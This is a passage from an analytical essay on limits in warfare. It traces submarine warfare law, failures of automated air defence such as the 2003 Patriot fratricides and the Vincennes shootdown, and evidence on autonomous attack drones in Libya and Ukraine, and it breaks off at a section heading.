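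The order to wage unrestricted warfare was ready long before the submarine force was prepared to carry it out. Crews had trained to attack warships, and the navy did not have reliable torpedoes until October 1943. It never wrote new limits to replace the ones it had dropped, and its official instructions, reissued in 1944, still required submariners to obey the London treaty. When Slade Cutter, a submarine captain, asked whether he had to keep sinking fishing boats, his admiral told him to follow his conscience. In January 1943 another captain, Dudley Morton, ordered his crew to fire on survivors of a troop transport, reasoning that every soldier who got ashore might kill an American. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war. Holwitt regards the shooting as a direct consequence of the decision to wage unrestricted warfare.

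### Dönitz and Nimitz at Nuremberg

After the war the Allies tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, partly for breaking the 1936 protocol. His defence argued that a submarine's own safety came before rescue and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. According to the judgment, as published by the history website PHDN, the judges answered that a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship pass. They found that Dönitz had violated the protocol but did not base his sentence on that violation. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the US commander in the Pacific, confirming that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare there from the start.

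In a passage quoted in Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, said that the Americans had acted lawfully and that both campaigns raised the same question about what the treaty meant. The judges did not accept that reading, but their sentence left the rule with little force. Holwitt notes that the protocol is still formally in effect and that Nimitz expected the United States to fight the same way in future naval wars.

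### How far the analogy reaches

Britain took just over five months to adopt gas because it had to make the equipment. The United States took hours to adopt unrestricted submarine warfare because its submarines could already sink ships without warning and needed only an order. Forces whose drones can already select targets are closer to the American position, so their rivals can expect little notice before those forces give up human control.

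Writers on military AI draw different lessons from these cases. Lin (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, takes submarines as a warning that the laws of war may not hold wherever they reduce the combat value of AI-enabled weapons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists gas, submarines and air attack as cases in which states wanted mutual restraint but could not maintain it in wartime. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes restraint on chemical weapons partly to their limited value and judges AI far more valuable, militarily and economically. That comparison is a stronger argument against a general ban on military AI than against a rule requiring human approval, which would not affect most uses of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) prefers nuclear arms control as a model.

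Scharre and Lamberth, who make the fullest use of both histories, conclude that complete bans tend to last better than rules allowing a weapon only in some circumstances, and that states must be able to comply without crippling themselves. A requirement for human approval of every attack is almost as simple as "no gas", which should help it last, but complying could put a state at a serious disadvantage. When jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that must wait for approval may be useless, much as a submarine was after it surfaced. An exception for defence would make the rule easier to keep but harder to interpret. Schelling listed "gas used only by defending forces" among the less obvious limits that states might have tried.

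The analogy is weakest on how easily each side can detect a breach. Soldiers could see and smell chlorine, and survivors could usually tell whether a submarine had given a warning, but the wreck of a truck does not show whether a person or a program chose it as a target. Retaliation in kind deters only if each side can tell when the other has broken the limit. With autonomy, a state might miss a real breach or retaliate for one that never happened, as Germany may have done with the imaginary French shell.

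Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, range or behaviour near other forces. For instance, states worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Inspectors could check such a ban more easily, but it would also cover drones that humans control, so armies that now rely on those would have much more to give up.

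## Air and missile defence: Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis

Armed forces had defensive weapons that could fire without a person approving each shot long before diplomats discussed autonomous weapons. The US Navy brought the Phalanx gun into service in 1980 and commissioned its first ship with Aegis, a combined radar, computer and missile system, in 1983. The US Army fielded Patriot, a mobile missile system for use against aircraft and later ballistic missiles, in January 1984. All three have this capability mainly because some attacks arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for a crew to judge them one at a time.

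### How much time a crew has

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect it is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. For a radar 20 m up a ship's mast and a missile flying at 5 m, this gives

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km.

At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship about 92 seconds later. At 850 m/s it takes 33 seconds. The crew cannot use all of that time to decide. Suppose the radar takes ten seconds to establish a track, and the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away with an interceptor that flies at 1,000 m/s.

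| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first possible detection to impact | 92 s | 33 s |
| Last 5 km | −17 s | −6 s |
| Detection and tracking | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for the decision | 60 s | 12 s |

A trained crew can ask a few questions in a minute, but in twelve seconds they can barely read the screen, and they have almost no chance of a second shot if the first one misses. Better sensors can give them more time. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could detect the same missile from about 235 km, which gives more than four and a half minutes even at the higher speed. A fleet with such an aircraft overhead and a working data link therefore has time for a human decision when a lone ship does not.

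Slow weapons can also overwhelm a crew if enough of them arrive at once. Forty drones flying at 50 m/s, first seen at 10 km, arrive after 200 seconds. An operator who spends 15 seconds on each drone needs 600 seconds for all 40, and will have dealt with only 13 when the group arrives. Three operators could just keep up if they divided the work perfectly and the guns needed no time to fire. One operator could instead approve an attack on the whole group, which keeps a human in the loop, but the approval would cover any friendly drone or helicopter that the radar had grouped with the attackers.

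The same arithmetic limits how much time a law can require for human decisions. In a 2026 policy paper, ARI, a Washington advocacy group on AI policy, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Forty such decisions in a row would take all 200 seconds, but the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems.

### What the operator does in each mode

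Phalanx, a ship's last line of defence, is a 20 mm rotary gun with an effective range of about 1.5 km. A missile at 300 m/s crosses that distance in five seconds, and one at 850 m/s in less than two. In automatic mode, a search radar finds an approaching object and the computer compares its speed and course with preset limits. A second radar then tracks both the object and the outgoing rounds so that the computer can correct the aim while the gun fires. When the target breaks up or stops being a threat, the gun moves on to the next. The operator can only hold fire or change the mode. In manual mode, the system still finds and tracks the target but waits for an operator to fire.

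The name of a weapon's mode may not show whether the weapon is free to fire. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic anti-aircraft mode but with "hold fire" on, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

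Aegis covers a much larger area and can track many targets at once. Public descriptions usually list four modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decides what to shoot at and when. In "automatic special" mode, the crew sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer determines how to carry them out. In automatic mode, the system runs the engagement while the crew watches. "Casualty" mode is for when the crew can no longer fight. The crew can override the computer in any mode, as long as someone is still able to do so.

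Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with 35 years of work on Patriot, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In both, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, while the crew adds information from other sources and applies the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode the operator is in the loop and must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the operator is only on the loop. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley criticises automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement.

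Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it, the guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched that mode on against Iraqi Scud missiles because engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for a person to run step by step. Hawley writes that apparent success made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

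### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's main job in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it did that well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot units fired at all nine, and the board judged that eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

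The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

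The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the board of inquiry, lists several contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types on sale worldwide, though they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated from headquarters, not that it fired automatically, since the crew launched the missile.

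Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The board says about one minute, and thinks the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. The board's estimate would have given the crew time for a second look, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system instead.

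Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, causing no casualties. About a week later, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

By then commanders had begun keeping the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor flew toward the false track, turned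 on its seeker and detected the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had enough information to abort the shot after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had followed their training. Both may be right about the director, but the safeguard was weak because a single ambiguous order could remove it.

The Defense Science Board found three broader faults. The encrypted IFF system worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share enough data, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than the war crews fought, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Iraq sent nine missiles towards defended areas.

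Patriot units mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But those mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units, because real targets were so rare. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot units had still made two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. A setting that is reasonable against a mass attack can therefore be reckless when real targets are rare, even with the same equipment and crew.

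The panel recommended more operator control. The Air Force had already gone further during the war by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Because approval could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allowed, Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

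### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes*, while exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. A person made the decision to fire, and the data from the ship's Aegis system were largely right.

The flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A crew member queried its IFF with a console that did not follow the target automatically, and he left the query aimed at the airfield. The console probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. He reported an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the crew kept that identification although the military code never appeared again and the airliner was transmitting a civilian one. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight. The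 room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The captain, Will Rogers, had meant to fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft ignored his warnings, but he held off because it was emitting no radar signals. Then a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The ship's tapes show that it climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, and the petty officer's own display would have shown the same. Rogers's air-warfare adviser could have checked by glancing at the console in front of him, but he passed the report on as fact. Rogers decided to fire seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to make that decision.

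The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided whether the ship fired. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship during a battle and answered no warnings. Crowe's view is more worrying for anyone who relies on a human check, because it implies that a crew with correct altitude data might have fired anyway.

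The case also does not show that Aegis should have been allowed to fire without human approval. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. If the crew had set it to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached without responding to warnings, it would have hit the same airliner.

Military doctors suggested that the petty officer had fallen into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress reject data that contradict what they expect. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives more weight to the design of the displays. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, and no indicator showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out during combat by comparing readings taken at different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships off Vietnam, had argued for such an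 indicator in the mid-1970s. His managers replied that there was little screen space, that operators already had too much information and that the Navy had not asked for it. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into such an indicator.

### Supervision under time pressure

The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification and the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked a correct reading, though both had formal control over the weapon. In 2004 the Army general responsible for air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that when something unusual happens they take time to notice it and understand the situation again. They also lose the skills needed to take over. He concludes that a highly automated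 weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon, whatever its official category.

According to Hawley's earlier study, the Army built up automation bias in the Patriot force over years by putting inexperienced soldiers in key positions, drilling them in routines, and not telling them about classification errors found in tests. This suggests that better training could help, and the Army did change some of its training after 2003. It also tried a larger coordination centre, on the view that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement. But friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still frequent in a 2006 test of new software. Hawley attributes much of this to poor preparation of the test crews, so the test is weaker evidence of what well-trained crews could do.

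This evidence comes from a few accidents and field tests rather than controlled experiments, and Hawley had opposed automatic mode since the early 1990s. His conclusions are still credible because he wrote the warning in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, and because the Defense Science Board also asked for more operator control. He would keep automatic fire because, he writes, operators who distrust the machine and insist on controlling too much could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack.

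Ding objects that accounts of this kind start too late, because contractors and procurement officials decide what a crew will see on the console long before the crew uses it. On both Aegis and Patriot, developers wrote detailed requirements first and left most user feedback until the design was nearly finished. One of his examples is a failure to fire, which an extra approval step would not have prevented. In 1991 a Patriot battery missed a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed crews would restart the computer more often.

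Newer software may make supervision harder. Aegis and Patriot use fixed if-then rules, as ARI points out, so engineers can trace afterwards why an input produced a particular output. A machine-learning system learns its rules from training data and can produce wrong outputs with high confidence when conditions differ from those data. If crews struggled to question a Patriot classification that followed written criteria, they are unlikely to find it easier to question one that nobody can fully explain.

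Similar mistakes have continued with other countries' systems and later versions of Aegis. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automated features in air defence, discusses the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases alongside the shooting down of two airliners, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020. Iranian investigators reported that the battery that shot down Flight 752 had not realigned its radar after moving, and that its operator fired without the required approval. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members ejected safely.

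### Whether defence is a safe exception

People who would ban autonomous attack often accept autonomous defence, and the US directive on autonomous weapons exempts some supervised local defences from senior review. There are good reasons to treat defence differently. The targets are missiles and drones, so a correct shot kills nobody. The weapon protects a known place, and its crew can usually stop it. The enemy has also acted first, which makes the decision to use force less open to dispute.

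These reasons apply best to a weapon like Phalanx, which can hit only targets already close to the ship. Accidents can still happen. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

They apply less well to Patriot and Aegis, whose missiles fly tens of kilometres through airspace that other people use. The target is an object rather than a person only if the computer or crew has classified it correctly, and the Tornado that a Patriot unit shot down had two men inside. The claim that the enemy acted first can depend on the same classification. Both Patriot crews and the crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were responding to an attack, but no Iraqi missile was approaching either Patriot unit when it shot down a friendly aircraft, and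 no Iranian fighter was diving at the *Vincennes*.

Asking whether a weapon is for defence or attack would therefore be less useful than asking how far it reaches, what else is flying within that range and whether operators can limit the automatic setting to the minutes when an attack is under way. By those criteria, a gun firing at drones over empty sea is much easier to justify than a missile battery near an international airport, although both are defensive.

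Rivals also have reason to worry about automated defence because it can shield an attack, as Egypt's air defences did in 1973. A destroyer that can shoot down every missile aimed at it can sail closer to an enemy coast and fire its own. If the defence works, the other side may send more or faster weapons, which again cut the defender's decision time and strengthen the case for automatic fire.

### The US counter-drone orders of 2026

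In autumn 2026 the United States eased its rules on defence against drones, though not mainly the rules on who may shoot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the deployment of counter-drone equipment at US bases and critical infrastructure (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). It was dated 28 September, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October. The memorandum ordered a review of how units get radio frequencies, and a single approval process to connect tested systems to military networks in days or weeks instead of months. Officials who review requests must treat delay as an operational risk.

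A corrected version followed, dated 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), this version requires senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". They must report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The correction was administrative. It removed references to a particular deputy general counsel and directed that completed legal reviews go to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser.

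Neither of Vincent's reports mentions a change in who may order a counter-drone weapon to fire, or permission for one to fire without an operator. The orders could still affect those decisions indirectly. An official who hesitates over a request must now report the hesitation as a risk, which is a reason to approve the request. More bases will also have these weapons sooner, including many bases in the United States, where almost everything in the air is friendly. If commanders there used automatic settings against the occasional hostile drone, they would face a more extreme version of the 2003 problem, with very few real targets among many aircraft they must not hit.

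## Autonomous attack drones from the Harpy to the war in Ukraine

Unlike Patriot and Phalanx, which engage approaching targets, an autonomous attack drone searches for targets over territory its owner does not hold. At least one model has been able to do this since the early 1990s. The best evidence that armies now use such drones against targets other than radars comes from wreckage in Ukraine, where each side jams the other's radio links.

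### The Harpy and why no race followed

Israel built the Harpy to destroy air defence radars. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find radars, and it circles there with a receiver tuned to radar signals. When it picks up a signal that matches one in its memory, it dives at the source without anyone approving that particular target. Israel has exported the Harpy for decades to buyers including China, India, South Korea and Turkey. In April 2020 a UN panel of experts (2021) identified one in Libya, among the weapons that had reached one side of the civil war in breach of an arms embargo.

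Governments have not explained why the Harpy set off no general race, but its design suggests some reasons. It reacts to a signal that few civilians produce, so it is unlikely to mistake a civilian vehicle for its target, though it will still kill the radar's crew and anyone standing nearby. The other side can counter it without a Harpy of its own by switching the radar off, although this temporarily blinds its air defences. Armed forces could also attack radars with missiles that homed in on the same signals, which aircraft had carried since the 1960s. In terms of the earlier model, a state lost little by being the only side without a Harpy, and it could often buy one if it wanted to.

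This offers little reassurance about drones that target vehicles or people. An army has far more trucks than radars and cannot hide them by switching them off, as it can with radars. A truck also looks much the same whether it carries shells or food.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. In spring 2020 forces allied to Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish help, pushed the army of Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The UN panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "fire, forget and find".

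Many journalists took the passage as the first report of a robot killing people autonomously. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), was more careful. It adds "Or so it would seem" after opening with an announcement of the age of autonomous warfare.

The headlines claimed more than the panel's wording supports. Because of the "or", it is unclear whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone hit any given convoy. The panel described how the weapons were programmed but did not describe any individual attack or write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. A press article reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes this last point, but it also reports that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons. In the panel's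 own text, those words follow a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and seem to refer to the systems rather than the troops.

STM disputes the account, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. EurAsian Times reports that the company's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator must press a button before the drone attacks and can cancel until it strikes. STM has obvious reasons to say this, but the panel's evidence was thin. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, on the French defence website Theatrum Belli, says the panel worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic, and relied on testimony and social media. The panel had no equipment to detect the drones' radio traffic, so it could hardly have known that there was none.

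The two accounts may be compatible, because a drone that keeps steering towards a target after an operator has chosen it also needs no data link for the last few seconds. Only the word "find" implies that the Kargu-2 searched for a target on its own, and nobody has published a recording, flight log or witness statement showing that it did.

### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

A person watching live video flies most of the attack drones in Ukraine. A jammer defeats such a drone by transmitting on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the nearer transmitter has a large advantage. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone, the jammer is 500 m from it and both transmit with the same power, then the jammer's signal at the drone is

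(10 ÷ 0.5)² = 400 times as strong.

Pilots can reduce that advantage with directional antennas, relay drones or rapid changes of frequency, but it grows as the drone gets closer to a jammer beside the target. The curve of the Earth can also block the signal. By the formula in the previous section, a pilot 15 km from the target with a 5 m antenna loses the line of sight when the drone drops to about 2 m, even over flat ground. Trees and buildings block it sooner. The pilot needs the link most during the final dive, but these effects make it most likely to fail then.

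Engineers have responded by moving the pilot's tasks into the drone one at a time.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Last-stage homing | Keeps a chosen object in view and steers into it | Which object to attack |
| Navigation without GPS | Compares the ground below with stored images or heights | The route, the destination and the target |
| Target recognition | Marks objects that resemble those in its training images | Whether to attack a marked object |
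| Free search | Combines the other functions and attacks what it recognises | The area, the time and the kinds of target, all before launch |

Last-stage homing is the most widespread of these. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that both sides have worked since at least mid-2023 on drones that store an image of a target and stay locked on to it when it moves. Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, works this way. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks on to a target, and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background. The software cannot tell a tank from a tractor, but the operator has already made that judgement, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous under the US definition.

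Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot interfere with and which keeps the pilot in full control. CSIS notes that the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosive and shortens the flight, whereas homing software has none of these drawbacks. An army can therefore keep a human in the loop under jamming if it accepts a shorter range and a smaller payload.

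Free search requires little new engineering but a larger change in how commanders control the drone. A drone that can navigate, recognise vehicles and home in on one already has nearly everything it needs to search, and the remaining step is to let it attack without human approval.

### Russia's V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence service first noticed the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, in September 2024 at a public event in Kazan, Russia. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It carries a 2.9 kg warhead and has an estimated range of 40 to 80 km, though a petrol version flies further. Ukrainians who examined recovered drones found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American computer suited to running image-recognition software, and a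 128-gigabyte drive that could hold pictures of the terrain for navigation. The intelligence service described the drone's key feature as its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025).

The early V2Us carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could fly them by video. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communications.

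This is the strongest physical evidence that Russia has taken humans out of the loop, because nobody can supervise or recall a drone that has no receiver. It does not prove that the drone picks its own targets, since a drone without a modem could fly to coordinates loaded before launch. The evidence that it picks targets comes from its computer, its software and the way the drones behave. CSIS reports that the V2U runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds and labels objects in images. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers "very achievable" but cautions that the intelligence service's general claim probably leaves out a lot of nuance.

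There is less evidence of how the V2U behaves. In May 2025 seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who works closely with the military, said the drones had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS presents the episode as a documented case in which the drones left a planned mission to attack what they had found. But this account appears to rest on Beskrestnov's interpretation, and an observer on the ground can't see why a drone turned. Long War Journal adds that, if the drones did select these targets, the software may have failed to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to treat them alike because Ukrainian troops often drive civilian cars.

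CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. That seems fair, though the absence of an operator is more certain than the quality of the machine's choices. The same Nvidia computer has been found in other weapons. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reports that the Ukrainians found one, along with an infrared camera, in a long-range Shahed drone they shot down in June 2025.

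### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported the case in August. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop.

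*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia module in the wreckage with unencrypted recognition software, so they could read what the drone was programmed to look for. Russia could prevent this in future drones by encrypting the software.

People had chosen part of the target even in this attack. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes a drone guided entirely by AI, but The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) explains that operators had directed it towards that petrol station and let the software choose what to hit there. The makers had reportedly trained the software to look for propane tanks, but the drone hit a building first. Whether the operators "selected" the target depends on whether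 one petrol station counts as a specific target group or merely as a place to search. If it counts as a target group, the drone was semi-autonomous under the US definition, although nobody supervised the attack. The three deaths also do not prove that a human pilot would have spared the station, since people had chosen to attack it.

### Ukraine's drones and its rule on human targets

Ukraine has automated many of the same functions. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists recognition, tracking and navigation over the last stretch of a flight, but finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets by themselves. One example is Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Just Security reports that operators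 picked the final groups of targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust course after losing the signal, rank the aircraft in view and detonate on impact.

The Hornet, which Ukrainian units were using against Russian convoys in spring 2026, may go further. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a report by the France 24 Observers, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that its partial AI guidance lets it select its own target. Nine of the 13 strike videos that the Observers examined showed attacks more than 80 km behind the front, where a pilot's radio link is hard to maintain. The videos do not establish whether a person or the AI chose the trucks.

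Ukraine's stated rule is stricter than this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of humans in the last stage of an attack. But this gives little protection to people inside objects that a drone may attack, such as the driver of a truck.

According to an unconfirmed report, Ukraine went past this limit two years earlier. In June 2026 Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, was reported to have claimed that Ukrainian forces tested a group of ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight in what the account calls "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware treats his claim as confirmation, whereas Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses only what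 the test would mean "if confirmed". An industry insider may know a lot about such a test, but may also gain from advertising it. Without video, logs or an official statement, the journal's more cautious treatment is better.

One academic consulted about the report inferred that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with humans in the loop. That would explain why no one has described a second such attack, but secrecy or the ban itself would explain it equally well.

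### Production figures and hit rates

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, spanning about 400 types. The drones most plausibly described as fully autonomous are a small share of the total. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching up to 30 to 50 V2Us a day, which would be 900 to 1,500 a month at that pace.

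Simple homing has spread more widely. CSIS counts about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet, a more refined Russian loitering munition. A basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and a Lancet about $50,000. Every mass-produced Molniya now has some basic AI functions. Russia's draft strategy for unmanned aviation sets targets of about 130,000 unmanned aircraft of all types a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035.

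Hit rates are much harder to establish. Neither CSIS's case study of the V2U nor Long War Journal's account gives one, so the launch figures show only how often Russia uses the drone, not how well it works. A drone that searches freely also needs a second measure, which is how often the things it hits are lawful targets. Armies have little reason to publish that rate, though they have good reason to measure how often the drone hits something.

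Video is poor evidence of whether a drone guided itself. Russian sources said upgraded Lancets had used autonomous guidance to hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage for CSIS thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

### What CSIS means by "fully autonomous"

Considering these functions makes it easier to resolve the apparent contradiction in CSIS's 2026 paper on defining autonomy. The paper describes a truly autonomous drone as one that can be given a goal and then plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. By that standard, nobody has fielded a drone with "end-to-end" autonomy. A V2U whose crew loads the route, the terrain images and the area to search would fall short.

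The same drone could still be fully autonomous in the sense used for weapons policy, because nobody approves or supervises the attack. The Harpy is fully autonomous in this sense but falls far short of the other, since it does little more than follow a radar signal. CSIS's study of Russian drones makes a similar distinction, describing Russia's achievement as "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive autonomy.

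Both statements are true under this reading, though the 2026 paper does not make it explicit. The paper calls the V2U "fully autonomous" directly after saying that nobody has reached end-to-end autonomy, so readers will get opposite impressions depending on which sentence they quote. The policy sense matters more for a state deciding whether to keep its own rule, because the rule concerns who approves an attack, not who plans the route.

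### Whether either side followed the other

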